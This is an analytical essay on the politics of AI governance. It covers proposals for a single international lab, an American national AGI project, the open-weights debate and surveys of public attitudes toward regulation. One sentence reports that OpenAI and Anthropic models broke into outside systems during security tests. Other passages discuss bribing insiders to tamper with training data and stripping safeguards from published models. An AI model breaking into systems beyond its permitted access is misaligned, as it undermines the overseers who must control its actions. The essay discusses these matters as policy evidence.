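Other proposals would give one laboratory a monopoly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a plan to centralise frontier training in one facility, supervised by an inspection agency. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for merging frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project.

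Giving a shared laboratory a monopoly would end the race between companies, but no competitor would be left to expose its mistakes, and its critics would have nowhere else to go. If it built superintelligence, whoever controlled it might be able to control everyone else. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that an international project would be more legitimate if its members were democratically accountable and came from every region. The founders would then have to either exclude China or drop the requirement for democratic accountability.

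MIRI's researchers respond to the fear of global tyranny by arguing that a treaty would lower the risk of permanent authoritarian rule, even though governments could misuse its powers to monitor chips and researchers. On the present course, they say, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. If they are right, q, the risk of abuse that regulation adds in the earlier example, would be negative. This argument supports a halt better than a joint laboratory, because the laboratory might still build superintelligence.

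### Did the argument override politics?

UN officials, European federalists and scientists in the arms-control tradition had reasons to favour international cooperation before AI became a concern. MIRI's researchers seem to have proposed their treaty for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner, and it later received large donations from Peter Thiel, a libertarian investor. Its researchers now justify the treaty by arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They also write that bans are "not usually the best way" to deal with dangerous technologies.

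Their treaty gives the UN almost no role, leaves much of the checking to national intelligence agencies and lets two governments veto everything, so they don't seem to have come to trust international institutions. As with Buterin, fear of AI seems to have changed which policy they support more than whom they trust.

This suggests, but only weakly, that an argument can override a political starting point. Nobody measured what the researchers thought of international bodies beforehand, and some may have had no firm views to override. People who accepted the danger but opposed a global treaty would also have been unlikely to join a team drafting one. A better test would start with people on record as hostile to international bodies and count how many accepted the argument and how many rejected it.

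Others who take the danger just as seriously reject the treaty, often because they expect China to cheat. Suppose two people put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and think a treaty would remove 8 points of it if China complied. If China cheated, the treaty would remove none of that risk and add 10 points of risk from Chinese domination. If the first person puts the chance of cheating at 20 per cent, they expect the treaty to lower total risk by 4.4 points. If the second puts it at 60 per cent, they expect the treaty to raise total risk by 2.8 points, and may want the United States to build superintelligence first.

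## Who wants a national AGI project?

People who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does disagree about who in the country should build it. Supporters of a national AGI project argue that the state must lead because advanced AI will determine which countries are powerful, a rival could get it first, and private companies can't protect it from that rival. Many nationalists accept the first two reasons but want to leave the work to companies.

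### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June of that year. According to Fortune (2025), it made him known well outside AI safety circles. He predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The essay's fourth section, *The Project*, describes how this might happen. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies could stay private and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and they could sell civilian products once the emergency had passed.

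His main argument is that an American lead in research is worth little if Chinese spies can steal a model's weights. The American company's safety precautions would also matter little, because the thieves needn't follow them. He doubts that any private company could keep out Chinese intelligence without the vetting, monitoring and physical protection that a government can provide.

He also thinks no chief executive should command what would be the world's most powerful weapon. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments. He writes that AI companies' own governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". OpenAI's board, for example, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days.

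Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast, but he also calls the project "the only sane" option. He describes himself as a big believer in the private sector who would almost never want heavy government involvement in an industry, and says he thought the same about AGI until he joined an AI lab. If this retrospective account is accurate, working there changed his view of AGI but not his general view of government. He has since founded a hedge fund that invests in AI, so he now profits when investors believe his forecasts, though a government takeover of the leading companies might hurt their shareholders.

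### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made an AGI project the first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) asks Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders before anyone else's.

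All 12 commissioners approved the report. Congressional leaders from both parties choose the commissioners, so the unanimous vote suggests that party affiliation mattered little. But Congress created the commission to look for security risks in trade with China, and people willing to serve on it probably worry about China more than most. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would work through contracts with AI companies and that the executive branch would settle the details. Those details include who would own the AGI and who could order the project to stop.

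Supporters of a national AGI project can't easily argue that the companies lack money. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The same share today would be roughly $125 billion, less than Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026. A government would mainly add secrecy, priority over other customers and a chain of command.

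### American policy since 2024

In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The Trump administration has been readier to make this comparison than to run AI development as a government project. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised private developers fewer rules and faster permits for data centres. That November, Trump ordered a "Genesis Mission" and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission is meant to give scientists AI tools and government supercomputers, and it leaves frontier development with the companies.

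Still, the US government has gained more control over the industry. It took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and acted against Anthropic in 2026. No merged national project exists, but the date Aschenbrenner forecast for one hasn't passed.

The commission has changed its emphasis too. In 2025 it urged Congress to start a broad initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Its AI proposals in November 2026, summarised in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), focused on restricting Chinese AI in the United States and exports of American chips. Anyone using a Chinese open-weight model for critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data would need an independent security assessment and an authorisation that expires.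 This is close to licensing, and politicians who would never require OpenAI to get permission might accept it because the developers are Chinese.

### Sovereignty programmes

Countries with little hope of winning a race to AGI often want enough AI of their own that nobody can cut off their access to it. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. President Emmanuel Macron urged the French to download the chatbot made by Mistral, a Paris company, instead of ChatGPT. India chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model. South Korea had five teams compete to build domestic models. It dropped the team led by Naver, the country's largest search company, after finding that the team's model relied on a component from China's Alibaba.

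These governments agree with Aschenbrenner that AI is a source of national power, but the foreign power they worry about is often the United States. Anthropic's European customers had no say when Washington made the company withdraw its models. A sovereignty programme is easier than an AGI project, because a model a year behind the frontier can still help run a tax office. For the same reason, rivals have little cause for alarm. But most of these programmes run on American-designed chips, so Washington could still limit them.

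### Nationalists who don't want a state project

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told a summit in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also promised that American AI would remain the world's gold standard. People who share his view want national champions, home-grown companies that the government promotes and regulates lightly. They believe what helps these companies usually helps the country, and that officials would slow the companies down.

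A joint report from House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares Chinese AI models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, even after Congress warned against it in 2012. The report finds that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance, and its first recommendation is to "Build the American Alternative".

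Steve Bannon wants China cut off from American AI, but he doesn't believe the AI companies are on the country's side. He distrusted tech companies before the debate over frontier AI began, and in 2017 The Intercept reported that he wanted Google and Facebook regulated like utilities. That year he also promised the "deconstruction of the administrative state", so he would have trouble trusting a federal agency to own superintelligence. Restraining the companies from outside fits his distrust of companies and agencies better than a state project does, though the government would still have to enforce the restraints.

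Chip exports divide nationalists in the same way. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Supporters say such sales keep China dependent on American technology, while Bannon's quarantine would forbid them. Both sides say they put America first, but they disagree about whether Nvidia's profits serve the country.

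People who aren't nationalists can also want the state in charge. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left to oligarchs. He and Aschenbrenner make very different cases, but neither trusts private owners with this technology. This distrust seems to be a bigger reason than nationalism for wanting state control.

### Would China sabotage it?

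"Superintelligence Strategy," a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, rejects the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's plan for a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI. It still wants the United States to compete hard with China, and it dismisses a voluntary moratorium on AI development as unverifiable. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of Scale AI, which supplies the Pentagon, when the paper came out.

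Hendrycks and colleagues argue that Chinese leaders would have reason to stop the project before it finished. If the Americans succeeded, China would be at their mercy, and if they lost control of their AI, it could destroy China along with everyone else. Chinese leaders might begin by bribing insiders to tamper with the training data, then attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at it. Building the data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and want governments to maintain it deliberately.

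A supporter of the project can reply that China would have the same motive to sabotage a private company that was close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". A company's data centre would probably be easier to attack than a military one, so the threat of sabotage could be a reason for the state to take over. This reply is strong, but it overlooks that a government announcing a race for a monopoly tells its rivals what it intends, in a way that a company selling chatbots doesn't.

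It's also unclear whether the threat would deter anyone. Spies can photograph a data centre from space, but they can't easily tell how close the model inside is to superintelligence. A government may therefore start a needless war by striking too early, or wait until it is too late. Nuclear deterrence had fewer such problems because each side knew roughly what the other's missiles could do.

### One president, one project

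One objection to a national project is that a single president would control the most powerful AI. Aschenbrenner replies that Americans already trust their institutions with nuclear weapons. But Gibbons points out that the president alone can order a nuclear launch, that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and that members of Congress have tried to limit that power. Nuclear weapons are therefore a poor example of checks and balances. They are also nearly useless against a president's domestic opponents, whereas superintelligence might be useful against them. Aschenbrenner relies on generals to refuse illegal orders, but a government with superintelligence might need far fewer people to carry out its orders.

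Gibbons has the same worry about the heads of AI companies, who can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. So the choice is partly between one powerful president and a few powerful executives. Someone who thinks the executives might cooperate against the public, or that one of them will soon pull ahead of the rest, has more reason to accept a powerful president. A project's rules could also split control, for example by requiring Congress or the courts to approve certain uses. The commission's recommendation included no such rules.

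### Would it be safer?

Aschenbrenner thinks competing companies would struggle to delay a training run for three months after a warning sign, since a rival might not wait. He thinks a single project with a secure lead could wait. He isn't confident that the government would do this well, but he trusts start-ups less.

Hendrycks and colleagues' account gives some support to both sides. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project leader, set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead once calculations put the risk below that. So a secret military project can be careful. However, Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials in a race with China might tolerate a chance of losing control of AI above 10 per cent, because they would think losing to China was worse.

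Secrecy would be another problem. Researchers at AI companies can now resign and warn the public, at some risk to their careers, but in a classified project they could go to prison for it. Although the project would improve safety by removing competition between American companies, it would also silence many of the people most likely to notice a mistake.

### What would change their minds about China?

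Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will reach superintelligence first if American companies carry on alone, and that a national project would halve that chance. The project would remove 10 percentage points of risk, so it would be worthwhile even if it added 4 points of risk from presidential abuse and 3 from sabotage or war, assuming all these outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of China winning were only 10 per cent, the project would remove 5 points and add 7. It is worthwhile only if that chance is above 14 per cent, so this person's support could depend on their estimate of China's progress.

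The evidence about China's intentions is mixed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines than about a race to AGI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, calls AGI a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning. SCSP (2025), a Washington group that focuses on technological competition, counted at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aim to achieve AGI. These claims can all be true, since a large government can fund AGI research while putting more effort into the priorities Chan describes. But if Chan is right, an American crash programme might persuade Beijing to change those priorities.

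Sources also disagree about how far behind China is. Researchers from leading Chinese companies put the chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at below 20 per cent, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. Asia Society sees this short gap as a reason against urgency, although it could also be used to argue for a national project. It argues that there is no finish line and that rivals would soon copy whatever the leader built, noting that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years.

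Aschenbrenner's argument depends on companies being unable to protect their secrets and the government being able to. Better information about Chinese research would do little to change it, because China wouldn't have to invent a model it could steal. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the frontier labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, but warns that a national project would also be hard to secure, partly because of its supply chains. Klaus Fuchs gave the Manhattan Project's bomb design to the Soviet Union despite the project's soldiers, fences and censors.

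The commission's research has moved closer to Chan's view. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy in which open models and manufacturing reinforce each other. The commission is as worried about China as ever, but its latest proposals fit that strategy better than a race to AGI would. New evidence may explain the change, but so may the arrival of some new members or the need to recommend something new every year.

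Once a project exists, evidence about the rival may matter much less. Many of the physicists at Los Alamos joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany wouldn't build one in time. Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost everyone else stayed and finished the bomb.

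## Why do people with opposed politics defend open weights?

A national AGI project would guard its weights like a military secret. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the model beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding and cost about 40 per cent less. Some officials in the Trump administration wanted to ban American companies from using such models.

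On 24 July, the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Its signatories include Andreessen Horowitz, the military contractor Palantir, and 1789 Capital, an investment firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. They also include Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has campaigned against technology monopolies for two decades. Their agreement suggests that political outlook alone does not determine people's policy preferences.

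### Three reasons to publish

The libertarian argument for open weights is that no authority should decide who may use a model. Open weights meet this goal better than light regulation could, because no later government can take them back. The US government was able to make Anthropic withdraw its best models in June 2026, but it couldn't have removed copies from thousands of private machines. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley ended his argument for open models with "We need to let the free market work" (Fortune, 2026).

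The anti-monopoly argument is that a customer who can download a model doesn't have to accept OpenAI's terms. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains how open weights lower prices. Any company with servers can offer a published model, so hosts compete until they charge little more than the cost of computing. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model scores three points below the best closed model on a capability index and costs 60 per cent as much. Lina Khan made a similar case for open weights in 2024, while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission.

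Openness does less to weaken the companies that own the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes and fill the memory of about 18 H100 chips. Those chips would cost roughly $560,000 at the price given earlier, so most users will rent hardware instead.

Nationalists expect the world to build on free models and want those models to be American. Trump's AI Action Plan made encouraging open weights a priority in July 2025, a year before Kimi K3. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, worries that developers now start with Chinese models whose makers must obey Beijing's content rules. It proposes giving American AI companies the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, the companies would publish capable open models on a fixed schedule,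 after independent risk evaluations.

Libertarians, anti-monopolists and nationalists agree only that the government shouldn't restrict open weights. A libertarian would object to a law that forced companies to publish their weights, but an anti-monopolist might welcome one. A nationalist might want the government to subsidise American open models and keep Chinese ones out of its offices.

Other countries have their own reasons for supporting open weights. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but also for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness with control. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, that built wholly or partly on models from France's Mistral.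 The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese models uncritically would only swap one dependency for another.

### Howard's argument about power

Jeremy Howard, an entrepreneur who co-founded the free machine-learning course fast.ai, wrote the fullest version of the argument about concentrated power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models, possibly enforced through licensing. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

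He argues that if AI stops improving before it becomes extremely powerful, the proposed rules would at worst be unnecessary and help some incumbents. He therefore focuses on the case in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

He argues that nobody can build a general-purpose model that is incapable of harm, just as nobody can build a computer that can't send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the model from the public and allow them only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Staff at the company that built the model would still have full access. They could retrain it for any purpose, study how it works and use it to build a better one, so their advantage over everyone else would grow.

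Anyone who cared about money or power would then want the full model too. Governments and large companies could train their own, since GPT-4 had cost perhaps $100 million. Others could bribe or blackmail an employee and copy the weights. Volunteers could train one by pooling their gaming chips over the internet, so effective enforcement would mean watching personal computers. Howard expects the rules to leave big companies, governments and criminals with the most powerful AI, while law-abiding people have nothing comparable to defend themselves with. Based on history, he thinks only violence undoes such imbalances.

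He would rather let everyone have the models, because he thinks most people will use them to create and protect. The law would regulate how AI is used instead of how it is developed. People who did harm would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. If a machine that prints DNA could make a dangerous virus, officials should secure those machines, which he considers much easier than restricting all the world's computers.

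This argument gets stronger as AI gets more powerful, so a warning about superintelligence would not by itself persuade Howard to support licensing. He resembles Colin in the earlier example, once Colin's estimate of government abuse rises along with his estimate of catastrophe. But if weights are as easy to steal as Howard says, power should not stay concentrated for long, which is in tension with his argument. He can answer, probably correctly, that theft would mostly help people with money or few scruples, but then the danger looks more like crime than monopoly.

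Two of Howard's other claims look weaker now. He wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Howard could count a test as a use, but rules that applied only to finished products wouldn't cover it. He also wrote "We have time", citing an estimate that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 was below 1 per cent. Three years later, an unreleased OpenAI model made advances on ten major open problems in mathematics.

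Howard's essay is hard to place politically. He quotes both Naomi Klein, a left-wing critic of corporate power, and Daniel Castro, a frequent critic of technology regulation.

### Three reasons to hold back

Some opponents fear misuse that nobody can reverse, because users can strip the safeguards from a published model and its developer can't recall it. The letter's signatories concede most of this, but they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes that equally good models will always favour defenders. In a post published by Anthropic, he worries that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

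A delay between the release of closed and open models might help with some dangers and not others. If open models trail by four months, defenders who use closed ones have four months to prepare. That is long enough to repair many software flaws, but not to develop a vaccine and give it to billions of people. So someone could consistently accept the open release of a model that was good at hacking and oppose it for one that was equally good at biology. Howard would object that the head start helps only the defenders whom the closed companies agree to serve.

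Amodei says he has never advocated a ban on open weights. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that market access could depend on passing such tests. That would be a form of licensing and would probably be harder on open models, because a company can fix a fault in a closed model after release.

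People who fear rival states have had two different worries about open weights. In a 2024 report, the NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, warned that other countries could use American weights to improve their armies and intelligence services. The agency also thought open weights could strengthen ties with allies, and the Biden administration decided against restrictions for the time being. By 2026 the worry was about Chinese weights inside American companies. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several attempts to restrict them, including a plan to make companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared that restrictions would stifle innovation stopped each attempt.

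Amodei takes the Chinese threat seriously but thinks open weights are largely irrelevant to it. According to PPC Land's summary of his post, the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives to its army. He would restrict chip sales and large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

The last group sees open release as corporate strategy. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness alone doesn't spread power, because a few companies still control the computing power and data. Nvidia, whose chief executive rallied other companies to sign the letter, can sell chips to anyone who runs a free model. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta could publish its Llama models because its business didn't depend on selling access to them. The same suspicion applies to the other side, since OpenAI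 and Anthropic would gain if their cheapest competitors disappeared.

Companies' reversals give this view some support. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and kept its later flagship models closed, then published the gpt-oss models in August 2025, months after China's DeepSeek had embarrassed the American companies. OpenAI signed the letter while still selling closed models. Meta moved the other way, judging one of its newer models "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Meta cited risk, perhaps sincerely, but it had also become more interested in selling AI. It has since published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. Neither company seems to have changed course because its view of the state changed.

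### Open models in late 2026

The best open models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached those scores earlier with private models, so the true gaps could be larger.

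The gap also varies by skill. The research group Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026, but its researcher Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag for hacking.

Developers can also try to make an open model safer by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute removed material related to biological weapons before training. The resulting models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, but could still use it if someone supplied it in the prompt.

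### Has this changed anyone's mind?

Libertarians who defended open weights before Kimi K3 mostly still do. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar and still advises the White House, took the model's success as proof that regulation was making America lose the AI race. He also accused the closed companies, which he called "already a duopoly", of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. Filtered training data could reassure people like him that developers can make open models safer without being forced to. Someone worried about misuse would reply that an attacker can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

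People who defend open weights because they oppose monopolies have even less reason to change their position, since a cheap competitor is useful whatever its nationality. In Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026), entrepreneurs and investors feared that banning Chinese models would give more power to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Nationalists have changed their views the most, though mainly on Chinese models. Their reason for supporting openness depends on whose models the world uses, and that was the subject of the news. Some now want restrictions, others want more American releases, and government policy includes some of both. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, there was no blanket ban by October, but the US government was turning to limits on its own purchases and support for domestic alternatives. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*,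 reported that the government's voluntary testing framework had left out open models and that officials were considering in August whether to include them.

Each outlook can also supply a reason for the opposite policy.

| Prior | Reason to defend open weights | Reason to oppose or limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the state | No authority should control access | Even a minimal state must prevent mass harm |
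| Distrust of big companies | Customers can leave dominant firms | Big firms use free models to sell chips and cloud services |
| National loyalty | The world should build on American models | Rivals can exploit American models or spread their own |

Dean Ball and Sacks both distrust regulators, but they disagree about open weights. Ball helped write the Action Plan that encouraged them. But Newcomer reports that Ball, now at OpenAI, has called open source "decelerationist" and said he expected the government to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for users of Chinese models. Sacks denounced him for it. OpenAI sells closed models, so self-interest could partly explain Ball's position, as it could for many of the letter's signatories.

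People's politics therefore seems to predict their reasons better than it predicts which side they take. The evidence comes from prominent advocates, who may also choose their reasons to suit an audience. For example, France's Mistral, Germany's SAP and Japan's Sakana AI all signed a letter calling for American leadership, but American nationalism was presumably not their motive.

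## Do political views predict which AI rules the public supports?

Surveys suggest that left-right ideology only weakly predicts whether someone wants AI regulated, and that trust in particular institutions is a somewhat better predictor of who they want to regulate it. In the United States, answers differ greatly by party on some questions and hardly at all on others. Survey respondents usually have no product to sell or audience to please, unlike many of the people who argue publicly about open weights, but most have thought much less about AI.

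### Left and right

Lundgren and Tallberg ran their seven-country experiment in December 2025. Each participant compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

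Proposals were 12.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen if they aimed at safety. That figure understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs. When the aims differed, people picked safety roughly 61 per cent of the time. They were close to indifferent about the proposals' other features, picking governments over firms and international rules over national ones between 52 and 53 per cent of the time.

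Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would lean more towards government rules. They measured ideology by asking whether incomes should be more equal, whether business should be in public hands and whether governments should provide for everyone. Left and right differed only modestly over who should write the rules, and ideology made no clear difference to whether people thought AI needed regulating at all. On a seven-point scale, people on the left scored 0.09 higher than people in the centre, which could easily be chance. By comparison, people with high incomes scored 0.62 higher than people with low incomes.

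Nationality mattered much more. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chances. Brackets mark results that could easily be due to chance.

| | Safety, not innovation | Government, not firms | International, not national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
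| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

People preferred international rules in every country surveyed except the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. This exception seems to reflect national advantage more than ideology. The strong Chinese preference for government authority is harder to interpret, since some respondents may have been reluctant to express any other view in a survey.

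The British left and right also differ less over AI rules than one might expect. In *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes series, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) compared the most left-wing third of their sample with the most right-wing third. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 76 per cent of the left and 70 per cent of the right chose laws that prohibit some uses and guide the rest. A government regulator's assurance that the AI was acceptable was chosen by 58 per cent of the left and 55 per cent of the right.

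These gaps remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, income and other characteristics, but they were small. Having basic digital skills, or a household income above £1,500 a month, raised the odds of choosing laws by about 70 per cent. Respondents could tick as many options as they liked, so this may partly reflect confident people ticking more boxes. Comfort is also an imperfect measure of support. Someone might find a law reassuring but still think it would cost too much, and someone already comfortable with AI might see no reason to tick anything.

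The British survey also placed respondents on a scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Laws appealed to 77 per cent of libertarians and 67 per cent of authoritarians. A libertarian on this scale is a social liberal, not necessarily a free-market advocate like Adam Thierer. The standard questions cover topics such as the death penalty, censorship and whether schools should teach obedience, while the left-right scale covers economic policy. Sippy and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe libertarians as preferring minimal state intervention. Their figures don't show how free-market libertarians view AI licensing.

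Political views did predict opinions about particular uses of AI in the survey. Among people on the left, 63 per cent worried that police facial recognition would lead to false accusations, compared with 45 per cent on the right. The left was more worried than positive about using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare payments, while the right was slightly positive overall. These disagreements barely affect support for "laws and regulations", perhaps partly because each person can imagine the law they would like. A socialist who pictures a ban on facial recognition and a conservative who pictures better protection of personal data would both say they support regulation.

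### Trust and values

Beliefs about institutions predicted people's choices better than left-right ideology did. Lundgren and Tallberg used one question, asked just before the experiment, to identify internationalists, and these people preferred international AI rules. Those who put national sovereignty first had essentially no preference between national and international rules.

This is the clearest link in the survey between a general outlook and a design for governing AI, but the questions overlap, since someone who favours international cooperation on global problems has almost answered the question about AI already. The result shows that people are consistent, but it would be more impressive if the researchers had measured internationalism months earlier with questions about trade or peacekeeping.

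Trust followed a similar pattern. People who trusted their government preferred government rules more strongly, while people who trusted technology companies preferred them only slightly. People who trusted the United Nations had a slightly stronger preference for international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned these comparisons. They also asked about trust after the experiment, so the choices people had just made may have affected their answers.

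In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, trust in government made no clear difference to whether people thought AI "requires regulation". *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a 2023 American survey, people who trusted the government were more likely to support regulation, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. But that survey asked about slowing AI development and banning some systems, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI requires regulation. Almost anyone can agree that it does, but a ban needs somebody to enforce it, so it makes sense that trust would matter more to people's support for one.

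People's values appeared especially important in an older survey. In spring 2021, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked 3,524 American adults whether the government should regulate AI. Age, race, income, political orientation and similar characteristics, together with how much people expected AI to benefit themselves and society, accounted for 8.4 per cent of the variation in the answers. Adding four values raised the figure to 20.1 per cent.

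The increase should not be credited entirely to politics, because political orientation was among the predictors from the start. Two of the four added values were individualism and egalitarianism, the cultural cognition scales described earlier. The other two were a general dislike of risk and scepticism about technology. Someone who agrees that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" has nearly given an opinion about AI already. The 20.1 per cent figure combines all four values and leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

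Like Colin in the earlier example, conservatives in this survey saw less benefit in AI than liberals did and were less willing to support its use, but they were also less willing to let the government regulate it. Egalitarians tended to expect more personal benefit from AI than other people did, which is the opposite of what we would expect from cultural cognition for a technology that large companies control. Few of these Americans had strong opinions about AI in 2021, so both patterns may have changed since.

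### American parties

Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI but trust different regulators. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) describes two Pew Research Center surveys. In June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In March, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. A third of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

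In these answers, many Republicans were probably expressing confidence in Donald Trump, who had returned to office two months before the March survey. Others may have thought that effective regulation is light regulation and expected him to provide it. If Republicans had been expressing a lasting belief about government, they should have trusted Washington less than Democrats did. The answers about the EU look more like a settled view, although Trump's quarrels with European governments may have influenced those too.

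By early 2026, most Democrats wanted more AI regulation, even though they probably still distrusted the government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. In the survey, 77 per cent of Democrats, 72 per cent of independents and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 8 per cent of the whole sample said it had done too much.

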